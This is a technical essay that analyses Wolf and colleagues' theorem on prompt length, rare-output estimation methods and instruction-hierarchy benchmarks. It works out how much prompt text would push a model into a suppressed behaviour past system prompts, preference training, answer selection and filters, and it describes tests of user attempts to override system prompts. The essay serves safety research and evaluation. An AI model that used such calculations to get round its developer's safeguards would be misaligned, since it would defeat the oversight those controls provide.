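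Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a test bed for better estimation methods. They fed inputs of independently drawn tokens to transformers with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They obtained the true frequencies from about 4.3 billion inputs for each combination of model and input type. They then chose tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000 (20.7 to 11.5 nats), and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 calls to the model.

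The most accurate methods used importance sampling. One draws from a different distribution q in which the event is common, and weights each hit by how much less probable it is under the original distribution p:

f = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x)] · [1 if x shows the behaviour, 0 if not]

For instance, if half the draws from q show the behaviour, and each of those draws is 5,000 times less probable under p than under q, the behaviour's frequency under p is one in 10,000 (own calculation).

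Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the network's internal activations. They split the activations from each of n ordinary inputs into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which gives n² synthetic cases. This was less accurate in their tests than importance sampling, but it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the behaviour, which is sometimes impossible in practice. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, one can calculate how often a given hash occurs, but no feasible search will find an input that produces it.

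Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to models of a more practical size, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B. They hold the question fixed and estimate how often the answer shows the behaviour. Their q is the same model, steered towards the behaviour but kept close to the original. With 500 samples they could estimate frequencies of about one in 10,000, where plain sampling would produce 0.05 hits on average (own calculation). For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and for made-up facts, they needed about 5% of the samples that plain sampling requires.

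A third family of methods splits one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. To estimate how often answers exceed 5,000 tokens, one can measure how often they exceed 500, then how often those exceed 1,000, and so on, and multiply the shares. Expressed in nats, the shares add, so six steps of one in ten make 13.8 nats (own calculation). Eshra and colleagues applied this to ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only the models' answers and as few as 200 queries. The estimates varied substantially with both the prompt distribution and the model. Eshra and colleagues say the estimates are for comparing models under a common set of prompts and do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

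Most errors in these methods change the predicted length only a little, because the length depends on the logarithm of the frequency. But if the estimated frequency is exactly zero, the formula implies that no prompt is long enough. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest targets, because the search finds no triggering input. Wu and Hilton dealt with zeros by fitting a correction, but fitting it required the true frequencies, which nobody would have in practice. Extrapolating from activations tends to overestimate the frequency instead. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error would do more harm. A developer who caps prompt length to suppress a behaviour should prefer the overestimate, because it errs towards a shorter crossover.

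In three of these studies, by Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu, and Eshra and colleagues, the model chooses its most probable token at each step, so only the inputs are random. Under the mixture assumption, the behaviour then appears roughly when the input has given the behaviour's component half the weight. The frequency they measure is the share of inputs that already work as prompts. These frequencies don't convert into α because the inputs are artificial strings of tokens. If the inputs were samples of the model's own text, the share would be at most about 2α, which would give an upper limit on log(1/α) (own calculation).

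Jones and colleagues use a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability the behaviour will reach in a much larger set. They estimate how probable the behaviour is after each query and look at the few queries where it is most probable. The logarithm of these top probabilities follows a power law in the number of queries, which they extrapolate to the larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts in one set of experiments were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough for a length estimate, but the forecast describes the most favourable query in a large collection, and a typical query may start many nats lower.

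### Reading both numbers from one curve

If one could compute probabilities under the component itself, a single experiment would give both α and β. Bayes' rule can be rearranged as

log [Q(s)/P(s)] = log(1/α) + log w(s)

where w(s) is the component's weight after the text s. Before any text, w(s) equals α and the right-hand side is zero. As text from Q accumulates, the left-hand side climbs by about β per sentence. Once w(s) is close to one, it levels off at log(1/α). The slope gives the evidence per sentence and the plateau gives the prior (own calculation). For the keeper and the columnist, the curve looks like this:

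| Sentences from the keeper | log [Q(s)/P(s)] in nats | Prior if one took this for log(1/α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 13.1 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 8 | 13.8 | 1 in 990,000 |
| 12 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

*(Own calculation.)*

Wolf and colleagues propose estimating the prior α using the KL divergence from the component to the unprompted model. They prove that this divergence equals log(1/α) if the components are disjoint, meaning that neither could produce any text the other produces. If the components overlap, the divergence is smaller. In the table, a divergence measured over one sentence would suggest a prior of one in ten for a component whose actual prior is one in a million. The divergence can't exceed the evidence in the continuation, so when the behaviour is very rare and the continuation is short, this method measures that evidence instead of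 the prior.

Strict disjointness would also make a length formula pointless. If no sentence could come from both components, one sentence from Q would rule out R, and no crossover could take more than one sentence. Wolf and colleagues treat disjointness as an approximation because text from their stand-in for the component was extremely improbable under the ordinary model.

In practice one has to use a stand-in for Q, such as a second model trained on keepers' diaries. The curve would level off with the true component, but with an imperfect stand-in it keeps rising at a gentler slope, because the stand-in's text continues to differ a little from anything the prompted model would write. If the curve reaches 40 nats after 20 sentences and is still rising by 0.5 nats per sentence, extending the late part of the line back to zero length gives roughly 30 nats for log(1/α) (own calculation). If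 the late slope is nearly as steep as the early one, the stand-in probably doesn't correspond to any component the model has.

Many commercial models don't return the probabilities of the text in a prompt, so this method won't work on them. One can still sample outputs after prompts of several lengths and estimate the log-odds of the behaviour at each length. If the keeper's voice appears in one output in 1,000 after three sentences and in one in 11 after five, the log-odds have risen from −6.9 to −2.3, or 2.3 nats per sentence. Extending the line back to zero length gives −13.8, a prior of one in a million (own calculation). This only works if the columnist's impressions are rarer than the measured frequencies, because the measured frequency can't fall below that of the impressions.

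### The measurements on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues measured both numbers on Llama 2 13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Nobody knows how to take a component out of a network, so they fine-tuned a copy of the chat version to act as one. For each behaviour, they trained on 450 of 500 statements that express it. In their main example, agreeableness, the rare component writes like someone who doesn't care about being kind or considerate. They also studied stated opposition to immigration.

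They ran two kinds of experiment. In the comparison experiment, the fine-tuned copy stood in for Q and the unmodified chat model for R. They prompted both models with text generated by the fine-tuned copy. After each prompt, they sampled 64 continuations of eight tokens from the fine-tuned copy and averaged the log-likelihood ratio between the two models over these continuations, then over ten sequences. The lower edge of the resulting curve gave β, a lower bound on the average evidence per sentence, and the upper edge gave the upper bound, β′. They used 30 sequences to estimate the variance σ².

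In the decay experiment, the researchers used the unmodified chat model as the whole model P and trained a different stand-in for Q on the same statements. They measured the divergence from this stand-in to the chat model as the prompt grew, then fitted a straight line to the values for the first three sentences. The line's intercept at zero prompt length was their estimate of log(1/α), and its slope was their estimate of β.

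| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| log(1/α), chat model | 18 to 30 nats | decay experiment |
| β, chat model | 20 for agreeableness | comparison experiment |
| β, chat model | about 5 to 10 | decay experiment |
| β, pretrained model | 1 to 2 | decay experiment |
| β′ | 30 for agreeableness | comparison experiment |
| σ² | 50 for agreeableness | comparison experiment |
| Fitted crossover | about 3 sentences for agreeableness | decay experiment |

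In both experiments, β was about twice as large for agreeableness as for opposition to immigration. Because the experiments agree on this, the ranking of the two behaviours is more credible than either absolute value.

Wolf and colleagues also tested whether such stand-ins could sort statements, using the older LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on statements that show a behaviour and another on statements that show its opposite, then assigned each statement to the copy that gave it the higher probability. For agreeableness, the method was right every time in both sizes. For a stated wish to acquire data, it was right 80% of the time in the smaller model and 95% in the larger one. The sign of the evidence is therefore usually correct even for a single statement. But some behaviours are much harder to tell from their opposites than others, so a value of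 β for one behaviour is a poor guess for another.

### Problems with the Llama 2 figures

The most serious problem is that the two experiments give different names to the same measurement. Both measure the divergence over eight tokens from a fine-tuned copy to the unmodified chat model, though each uses a different copy. The comparison experiment calls this divergence β, while the decay experiment calls its value at zero prompt length log(1/α). The results are therefore similar, at 20 nats for β and 18 to 30 for log(1/α). As in the table for the keeper and the columnist, the supposed prior may be just the evidence that eight tokens contain.

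The shape of the decay points the same way. If the stand-in were a true component with log(1/α) = 30 and a constant 10 nats per sentence, the divergence over the next sentence would stay near 10 until the crossover and then drop, as it does for the keeper, instead of falling in a straight line:

| Sentences in the prompt | Straight line, 30 − 10n | Exact value for the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10.0 |
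| 1 | 20 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0 |

*(Own calculation. The line stops at zero.)*

The straight line comes from an upper bound in Wolf and colleagues' appendix. They say that the bound isn't necessarily tight and that the fitted values are approximations. Averaging over sequences that cross at different lengths could turn the sudden drop into a slope, but it couldn't raise the starting height above the evidence in one reading.

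The fitted line is also too high overall, because a true component's average divergences can add up to at most log(1/α). A line that starts at L and reaches zero after three sentences has the values L, 2L/3 and L/3, which add up to 2L. So if the readings are right and the stand-in is a true component, log(1/α) must be at least 36 nats when the line starts at 18, and at least 60 when it starts at 30 (own calculation). The behaviour would then be far rarer than the published figures suggest. The crossover would still come after about three sentences, because β would be proportionally larger, so the fitted crossover is the most reliable number in the set.

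For the same reason, α and β should come from the same experiment. Dividing the decay experiment's 30 nats by the comparison experiment's 20 nats per sentence gives 1.5 sentences, but the decay experiment's own line reaches zero at 3 sentences (own calculation).

The figure of 20 nats covers only eight tokens, which is 2.5 nats per token. If the evidence continued at that rate, a 20-token sentence would carry 50 nats. If the fine-tuned copy and the chat model differ mainly in how they open a sentence, the remaining tokens might add almost nothing, and the sentence would carry little more than 20 nats. It can't carry less on average, since a KL divergence never falls when it covers more of the text (own calculation). A crossover length based on 20 nats per sentence is therefore more likely to be too long than too short, other things being equal.

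This also affects the lengths for randomly drawn prompts. Wolf and colleagues calculated σ² over whole sequences of sentences but β over eight tokens, so their ratio mixes two units. With 50 nats per sentence, the variance term for a 90% chance of success would fall from 5 sentences to 0.8 (own calculation).

The value of β′ needs similar caution. Wolf and colleagues use it to work out how strongly ordinary text in the prompt returns the model to its usual behaviour. Their theorem requires a divergence averaged over sentences generated by the ordinary component, but in the experiment they averaged over text from the fine-tuned copy, and the two averages can differ. They also give the ratio of β′ to β as 2 to 3 in one place, but their figures for agreeableness give 1.5.

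Evidence also depends on context. In another test, Wolf and colleagues put a neutral passage before the text from the fine-tuned copy. The divergence was lower over the neutral part and returned to about 20 nats once a sentence showed the behaviour. Neutral filler therefore lengthens a prompt without adding much evidence.

Finally, a fine-tuned copy isn't a component, though Wolf and colleagues argue that it should resemble one if the original training data contained similar statements. That is plausible for opinions people often express online. But fine-tuning on 450 short statements also teaches the copy their style, and any difference in style counts as evidence in these measurements. A writer's real diary pages have a different style and might carry much more or much less evidence per sentence.

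These results are for a model from 2023. More recent studies of rare outputs cover newer models but report only frequencies, not the evidence per sentence. Anyone who needs a prompt length for a current model should measure β on that model, using the kind of text that will go into the prompt.

### Does preference training raise the evidence per sentence?

Wolf and colleagues ran the decay experiment on the pretrained version of Llama 2 and on the chat version, which was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to give answers that people prefer. For both behaviours, β was about five times smaller in the pretrained model. They conjecture that preference training reduces the prior of an unwanted behaviour but makes it easier to distinguish from the model's other behaviours.

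A simple mechanism would have this effect. Suppose the keeper writes about the lamp in every sentence and the columnist in one sentence out of ten, so that each mention carries 2.3 nats of evidence for the keeper. An editor then trains the columnist to avoid the subject until he mentions a lamp only once in 1,000 sentences, which raises the evidence to 6.9 nats per mention. If the same training lowers the keeper's prior from one in a million to one in a trillion, the crossover falls from six sentences to four (own calculation). In general, training shortens the necessary prompt whenever it multiplies β by more than it multiplies log(1/α), even if the behaviour almost disappears from ordinary outputs.

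If the conjecture is right, a developer can't judge from a behaviour's frequency alone how well training has suppressed it. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the conjecture might also explain an earlier finding that some unwanted behaviours become more common with more preference training. They leave the conjecture open. The evidence for it is thin, because it covers only one pair of models and two behaviours, and the slopes come from the same straight-line fit that causes the problems above.

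The two tests also differed in layout as well as training. Wolf and colleagues laid out the text differently for the pretrained model because the chat layout has no special meaning for it. Preference training may also make a model's style more uniform. The chat model would then assign a lower probability to almost any text outside that style, whether or not it showed the behaviour, and the measured β would rise for diaries, recipes and legal notices alike.

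A more telling test would compute the probability of the same texts under both the pretrained and the chat model. The texts could be several pages of a keeper's diary and several pages by a landlubber in the same style. If preference training has made the keeper's voice in particular easier to distinguish, the chat model should lower the probability of the keeper's pages much more than that of the landlubber's. If both fall by the same amount, the fivefold difference is mostly due to style.

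## Adding length for system prompts, model replies and answer selection

The lengths worked out so far assume that the model has seen only the prompt and that the user gets its first answer. But in chat services, a system prompt usually comes before the user's text, the model's own replies accumulate in the conversation, and some services generate several answers and show only the best. Wolf and colleagues prove a length correction for each case. System prompts and earlier replies add text typical of the model's usual behaviour, so the improbable behaviour starts from lower log-odds. Selecting among answers doesn't change the log-odds, but it raises the level they must reach before the improbable behaviour appears in the answer shown.

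### System prompts

Theorem 2 covers a system prompt of |s₀| sentences. To the length in Theorem 1, it adds

(β′/β)·|s₀| + (σ/β)·√(|s₀|/δ) + 1

sentences, and a suitable prompt of the combined length then exists with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem needs several conditions beyond those of Theorem 1:

- The system prompt is a random sample from R, the ordinary component.
- Text from R favours R over Q by less than β′ nats per sentence on average, and the variance of this evidence is below σ² per sentence.
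- Q stays β-distinguishable from R after any text whose last sentence shows the behaviour.
- Any sentence that shows the behaviour is more probable under Q than under R, whatever came before it.

The proof tracks the log-odds. On average, the system prompt lowers them by at most β′·|s₀|. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that it lowers them by a further σ·√(|s₀|/δ) or more is below δ. The user's text has to make up this loss at β nats per sentence, so both terms are divided by β. The extra sentence opens the user's text and shifts the context towards the behaviour, but the proof counts the evidence from that sentence as zero.

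(The 2023 preprint prints log 1/δ instead of log 1/ε in this theorem. The proof and the 2024 conference version have log 1/ε.)

The table uses Wolf and colleagues' figures for agreeableness in Llama 2, which are β′/β = 1.5 and σ/β = 0.35, with δ = 0.1.

| Sentences in the system prompt | Average term | Variance term | Total added, with the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
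| 10 | 15 | 3.5 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 150 | 11.1 | 162.1 |
| 500 | 750 | 24.7 | 775.7 |

*(Own calculation.)*

These ratios are uncertain. With ratios of 3 and 1, the highest that Wolf and colleagues mention, a system prompt of 500 sentences adds about 1,570 sentences (own calculation).

The prior hardly affects the required prompt length when the system prompt is long. At β = 20, with a prior of 30 nats and a tolerance of 0.1, the prompt must be 1.7 sentences long without a system prompt and about 777 with a 500-sentence one. Lowering the behaviour's prior probability from one in 11 trillion (30 nats) to one in 10^100 adds only ten sentences in either case. With a ten-sentence system prompt, the same change raises the required length from 21 to 31 sentences, so the prior still matters there (own calculation). When estimating a length for a service with a long system prompt, most of the effort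 is therefore best spent measuring how much evidence that system prompt provides.

### How much one system prompt delayed the change

Wolf and colleagues also measured the effect of a system prompt. They prompted Llama 2 13B chat with text from the stand-in for the rare component, sampled 32 replies after each sentence, and sorted the replies by hand. With the default system prompt, the model's behaviour changed about one sentence later than without it. Theorem 2 adds 3.6 sentences even for a one-sentence system prompt.

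The measurement is consistent with the theorem, which allows for shorter prompts, but the gap is large. There are several likely reasons. The theorem allows for an unlucky draw, while the experiment reports an average. The theorem also allows for every sentence of the system prompt to count against the behaviour at the full rate of β′, but real system prompts contain many sentences about dates, tools and formatting, which give the model almost no evidence about whether a lighthouse keeper is writing.

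The value of β′ can also be much smaller than β. Suppose the keeper mentions the lamp in half of his sentences and the columnist in one out of 1,000, and they otherwise write alike. An average sentence by the keeper carries 2.8 nats of evidence for him, because he is 500 times as likely to mention the lamp. An average sentence by the columnist carries 0.7 nats against the keeper, because half of the keeper's sentences also leave out the lamp. Offsetting 500 sentences by the columnist then takes about 124 by the keeper, before the variance term, instead of 750 (own calculation).

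Another reason is that developers write system prompts on purpose. The theorem treats the system prompt as text that the columnist happened to write and the keeper would have been unlikely to write. If many training conversations had the same kind of system prompt followed by a reply in the keeper's voice, the system prompt would be about equally probable under both components and would provide little evidence for either one.

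A delay of one sentence means the whole system prompt provided about as much evidence as one sentence of the user's text. However, this result comes from one system prompt of one length on one model, so we can't tell whether the delay grows in proportion to the system prompt's length. Testing that would require system prompts of, for example, 5, 50 and 500 sentences on the same subject.

Wolf and colleagues write that the required prompt "must be linear" in the length of the system prompt. Theorem 2 doesn't prove this, because it only gives a sufficient length. A developer who wants a minimum can use the surprisal limit. If a system prompt provides 100 nats of evidence against a behaviour with a prior of 30 nats, any prompt that makes the behaviour dominant must have a surprisal of at least 129.3 nats. That is about 43 tokens if the model gives each one a probability of one in twenty (own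 calculation). This minimum depends on how much evidence the system prompt provides, not on how many sentences it has.

### The model's own replies

If a user asks for a diary entry and the model answers in the columnist's voice, that answer becomes part of the text the model reads next. Theorem 3 covers a conversation with n such replies, where reply i has |aᵢ| sentences. To the length in Theorem 1, it adds

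Σ [(β′/β)·|aᵢ| + (σ/β)·√(n·|aᵢ|/δ)] + n

sentences, where the sum runs over the replies. The conditions are those of Theorem 2, except that the limit β′ must now also hold after any text that ends with a sentence showing the behaviour. The proof takes every reply to be a sample from R.

With the same ratios as before, ten replies of five sentences each add 163 sentences to the required prompt length, but a system prompt of 50 sentences adds only 84. Most of the difference arises because the proof requires each reply to stay within its own limit and allows each a tenth of the total failure probability. If the variances of all the replies are summed first and Cantelli's inequality is applied once, the replies add only 93 sentences (own calculation).

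The theorem also limits how long any one user message has to be. In this example, no message needs more than about 17 sentences (own calculation), so capping the length of each message doesn't cap their total length. A safeguard based on prompt length would have to count the whole conversation.

Theorem 3 accounts only for replies that work against the behaviour, but under the mixture assumption some replies help it. Suppose the keeper has 1% of the weight when the model replies. The columnist writes the reply in 99 conversations out of 100, and the keeper's weight falls towards zero. In the other conversation, the keeper writes the reply and his weight rises towards one. The average weight across all the conversations stays at exactly 1% (own calculation). Once the keeper has most of the weight, he also writes most of the replies, so his voice tends to persist.

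Some evidence suggests that real models treat their earlier replies as examples. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, gave models a conversation history with error-free replies. Scores stayed largely stable as the number of turns grew, and the paper suggests that models could imitate the earlier replies, which already followed the user's instructions. This fits Theorem 3, in which every well-behaved reply makes the next one more likely.

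In *SEQUOR* (2026), by contrast, models followed standing instructions less well as a conversation went on. When the instructions changed at random points, performance fell by 27% on average between the first turn and the last. Theorem 3 has no term for instructions whose effect weakens with distance, so a correction that counts every earlier sentence at full weight may be too large in a long conversation. Part of the decline could instead come from the difficulty of keeping track of changing instructions.

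### The best of several answers

Some services sample n answers and return the one that a scoring model rates highest. Theorem 4 assumes that the scoring is perfect, so that the keeper's voice reaches the user only if all n answers are in it. The correction is

(log n)/β

sentences. For the best of 100 answers, this is 0.23 sentences at β = 20 and 4.6 at β = 1. Even for the best of a million, it is only 0.69 sentences at β = 20 (own calculation).

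The correction is small because more text quickly raises the keeper's weight towards one. If that weight is w, all n answers come from him with probability wⁿ, which for 100 answers exceeds one half once w is above 99.3%. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, each sentence shrinks the columnist's weight by a factor of e^β, so reducing it to about 1/n takes about (log n)/β more sentences (own calculation).

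However, the theorem needs a stronger condition than the one it states. Its proof treats the returned answer as an ordinary sample from Q whenever all n answers come from Q, but the scoring model would still return the least keeper-like of them. Suppose 5% of the keeper's answers show no trace of his voice. His average score is still close to −1, as the theorem requires, but 99.4% of batches of 100 contain at least one such answer, and the service returns one however long the prompt is (own calculation). The correction is reliable only if the component shows the behaviour in nearly every answer, with exceptions much rarer than one in n. For behaviours that are absent from some answers more often than that, selecting among many answers could be a far better safeguard than (log n)/β suggests.

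Real scoring models make mistakes, which has the opposite effect. If the scoring model can't detect the keeper's voice, the voice doesn't affect which answer it selects, and no correction is needed.

### Training that ranks system prompts above users

In the mixture, a sentence affects the result only through its probability under each component, and the theorems have no separate term for who wrote it. But developers train chat models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt overrides any conflicting user instruction. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines this hierarchy in terms of a set of acceptable answers. The system prompt fixes the set and a user's instruction can narrow it, but the model should ignore any instruction that no answer in the set satisfies.

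If a model followed the rule perfectly, a thousand sentences from the user would not outweigh one conflicting sentence from the developer, so no prompt would be long enough. The theorems instead treat the text as evidence that adds up, so the user can always outweigh the system prompt by writing more.

Real models are somewhere in between. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher- and lower-ranking instructions. The share of cases in which it followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 benchmarks. In one test of conflicts between system prompts and users, it rose from 84% to 95%.

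In that test the odds of obeying the system prompt rose 3.6-fold, which is 1.3 nats, or about a quarter of a sentence of user text at β = 5 (own calculation). This probably understates the effect of the training, because the average includes some conflicts that the model always handles correctly and some that it almost never does. The shift in any particular conflict may be much larger.

Models also differ widely in how often they follow the system prompt when the user contradicts it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the system prompt in 84.6% of these conflicts on average. GPT 5.4 did so in 98.3% and Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%. A correction measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the correction another model needs.

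The wording of the system prompt also mattered. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses that reinforced a rule and told the model to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance with direct requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Theorem 2 can represent this only as a change in how much evidence the system prompt provides, since a few clauses barely change the prompt's length. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites earlier work in which stating the hierarchy in the prompt offered little benefit. The two findings may be compatible, because stating a general hierarchy is different from strengthening a specific rule.

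These results don't give a value of β for user text under such training, because the tests measure how often models obey, not how obedience changes as the opposing text grows. The tests also use conflicting instructions, whereas pages from a keeper's diary give the model no instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training in which the model must work out which parts of a user's request conflict with the system prompt and still help with the rest. A model trained this way might give a diary its full weight as evidence if the system prompt doesn't mention style. One could measure the effect of the training by comparing the log-odds curves for the same diary pages before and after it, under a system prompt that asks for a different voice.

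### Filters outside the model

The theorems describe only the model's own distribution, with its weights fixed. They do not cover separate filters on inputs or outputs, or activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. Wolf and colleagues suggest in their conference slides that activation steering might remedy the weakness they describe.

Unlike best-of-n selection, which always returns an answer, an output filter can return nothing. If a filter blocks 99% of answers in the keeper's voice regardless of the prompt, at most 1% of requests return an answer in that voice, even if the prompt gives the keeper nearly all the weight (own calculation). Adding diary pages doesn't raise this limit unless the extra pages also make the answers harder for the filter to recognise.

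An input filter could use the same evidence that shifts the model. If it could compute a prompt's likelihood ratio, it would catch every prompt that brings the keeper to even odds. It would rarely flag the columnist's own writing, which almost never reaches that threshold by chance. Real filters don't have access to the components, so their error rates have to be measured separately.

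## Checking that the model weighs evidence as the proof assumes

All the lengths so far depend on the mixture assumption. If a prompt doesn't reweight fixed components by Bayes' rule, a length of log(1/α)/β can be far too short, and there may be no sufficient length. Readers of Wolf and colleagues' paper argued about this in comments on an online forum in 2023.

### A counterexample and its withdrawal

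Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, quoted the abstract's claim that suitable prompts exist for any behaviour of finite probability, and said it clearly couldn't be true in full generality. He offered a counterexample to Theorem 1. His model can write three sentences, A, B and C, and only C shows the behaviour. At the start of a text it writes A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. After any other text it writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2.

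Shah split this model into two components. One has weight 0.8 and always writes A. The other has weight 0.2, starts with C, the behaviour, and then writes only B. The two never write the same sentence, so each sentence is infinitely strong evidence for one component over the other. Yet no prompt can make C likely, because C occurs only at the start of a text.

A commenter named Lukas replied that Shah had misread a condition. The theorem limits the supremum of the component's score over all prompts, so the component must show the behaviour even after the least favourable prompt. Shah's second component fails this condition because it writes only B after C. Shah agreed that he had read the supremum as an infimum, which would require the behaviour after only one favourable prompt, and withdrew the counterexample.

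It has a second flaw, which nobody in the exchange mentioned. Shah's split is correct for individual sentences but not for whole texts. His model gives A followed by B a probability of 0.16, but a mixture of his two components would give it zero, because neither component produces both sentences (own calculation).

The abstract and the condition that Shah discussed match the preprint that Wolf and colleagues dated 21 April 2023, so he probably read that version or one close to it. The current abstract limits the claim to "within the limits of this framework". The current version also weakens the condition on evidence, requiring more than β nats only on average over text from the component, rather than after every possible prompt. It still includes the condition that Shah misread.

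### The objection that remained

Shah still found the theorem uninformative. As he read it, if a behaviour is always possible and one can always supply evidence for it, then enough evidence makes it probable.

Johannes Treutlein, another commenter, argued that the result depends mostly on the mixture assumption. He described a model that ignores its prompt and, for every sentence, draws from a bad distribution with probability α and from a good one otherwise. Bad sentences are always possible and easy to tell from good ones, but no prompt, however long, changes how often they appear. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no component that always draws from the bad distribution.

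Such a model fits the theorem's form only if the prior depends on the length of the text. Suppose the model picks the keeper for 1% of sentences and the columnist for the rest, and the two never write the same sentence. Let Q be the texts written entirely by the keeper. Among texts of 100 sentences, Q has a weight of 0.01^100, so it takes 460 nats of evidence to reach the crossover. Each sentence from the keeper adds 4.6 nats of evidence for Q, so the crossover comes after 100 sentences, at the end of the text. Among texts of 1,000 sentences, it comes after 1,000 (own calculation). A value of α is therefore useful in the length formula only if it stays the same for longer texts.

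Treutlein also pointed out milder violations, such as a model that ignores only some of the sentences in its prompt. If it ignores half of them at random, the keeper needs about 12 sentences instead of 6. But if it uses only the latest five, his probability never rises above 9%, however long the prompt (own calculation).

Treutlein did see some value in the paper. The "Waluigi effect" is a conjecture that training a model to play one character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. People discussing it often assume that the model infers its character by Bayes' rule. Treutlein called this assumption substantial, but he thought that, given the assumption, the theorem formalises their argument.

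### How the authors defend the assumption

In appendix A of the current version, Wolf and colleagues discuss the assumption and stress that the mixture applies to whole texts, so the weights behind a reply can change greatly with the context. They say people observe this in language models. This is a fair answer to the example of the prompt-ignoring model, since real models plainly respond to their prompts, but it doesn't establish that they respond at the rate Bayes' rule requires.

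Wolf and colleagues also report that statements expressing a behaviour and statements expressing its opposite form separate clusters in the internal representations of LLaMA models. The network evidently distinguishes the two, but it could do so without weighing the two possibilities correctly. They leave to future work whether the distributions of actual models decompose as the proof assumes.

The paper's main argument, that text from many sources is always a mixture of those sources, applies to a network only as far as it has learned the rare sources. Suppose one document in a million is a keeper's diary of 100 sentences, and the model never recognises the keeper. It then loses about 230 nats on each diary, compared with 13.8 for the correct mixture. Averaged over all documents, the difference is 0.0002 nats per document (own calculation). Training therefore puts very little pressure on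 the network to weigh this author correctly, although a network that has learned to recognise authors in general may do so anyway.

Grouping all the other sources into one component R causes another difficulty, because a prompt also shifts the weights inside R. Suppose R includes a harbour master with a prior of one in 10,000, who writes much like the keeper. Each of the keeper's sentences favours him over the columnist by 2.3 nats, but over the harbour master by only 0.2 nats. The harbour master overtakes the columnist after about four sentences, and the keeper overtakes the harbour master only after 23. A β measured on the first sentence or two would give a predicted crossover of 6 sentences, and the smallest β, 0.2, would give 69 (own calculation).

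The April preprint deals with several personas separately. It assumes that each further sentence is expected to favour the chosen persona over every other by more than β nats, whatever the earlier evidence. In this example, the largest β that satisfies the assumption is just under 0.2, so the guarantee holds but the predicted length is three times too long. A writer who wants a particular character, not just a similar one, should therefore measure β against the closest rival persona.

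### A model that can switch authors

Treutlein's other example is a model that can change characters in the middle of a text. Ordinary documents often do this, as when a newspaper article quotes a diary for a paragraph and then returns to the reporter's voice. If a model can do this, either the component that shows the behaviour also produces sentences without it, which violates the theorem's condition on Q, or the model isn't a mixture with a component that always shows the behaviour.

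Suppose that between any two sentences the keeper hands over to the columnist with probability r, and that the columnist never hands back. Each sentence in the keeper's voice multiplies the odds that the keeper wrote it by e^β. The probability that he also writes the next sentence is 1 − r times the probability that he wrote this one. While the keeper's weight is small, each sentence of the prompt therefore multiplies it by about

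e^β(1 − r)

If this factor is below 1, the weight shrinks as the prompt grows. With r = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the factor is 0.946, so after 100 sentences in his own voice the keeper's weight falls from one in a million to about four in a billion. With fixed components, the same evidence per sentence would bring him to even odds after 277 sentences (own calculation).

If the factor is above 1, the keeper's weight for the next sentence rises towards a ceiling of

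1 − r / (1 − e^(−β))

This is close to 1 − r when each sentence carries a lot of evidence, but it can be much lower when the evidence is weak, and the behaviour may then become more common without becoming dominant. The table uses a prior of one in a million and r = 0.1.

| β in nats | Sentences to reach half the weight, fixed components | Same, with switching | Highest weight with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
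| 2.3 | 6 | 7 | 89% |
| 1 | 14 | 16 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 56 | 108 | 55% |
| 0.15 | 93 | never | 28% |
| 0.05 | 277 | never | stays below the prior |

*(Own calculation. Each sentence carries exactly β nats.)*

Switching thus makes little difference to the crossover of a distinctive behaviour, but it can prevent a crossover for a subtle one. It also limits how small the tolerance can be. With r = 0.1, no prompt can bring the keeper's share of next sentences to 99%, whereas under Theorem 1 a few more nats would be enough to reach any tolerance.

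The effect reverses if the columnist can also hand back to the keeper, say with probability one in a million after each sentence. The keeper's weight then never falls below about one in a million, however much the columnist has written. After a system prompt of 500 sentences in the columnist's voice, seven sentences from the keeper are still enough (own calculation), while Theorem 2 allows for hundreds. Switching may also explain why Wolf and colleagues measured a delay of only about one sentence with a system prompt.

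### Testing with the total excess loss

A model's log-loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the text. The excess loss, log [Q(s)/P(s)], is the model's log-loss minus the component's. Under the mixture assumption, the excess loss can't exceed log(1/α) for any text, by the same inequality that gives the cumulative bound on the KL divergence. If the excess loss rises without limit as the text grows, no positive α satisfies the assumption.

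The test uses the same curve that gave α and β earlier, continued over a much longer text from the component. For the keeper, with a prior of one in a million and 2.3 nats per sentence, three kinds of model give these totals:

| Sentences from the keeper | Fixed components | Switching, r = 0.1 | Prompt ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 23.0 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 24.2 | 230 |
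| 1,000 | 13.8 | 119 | 2,303 |

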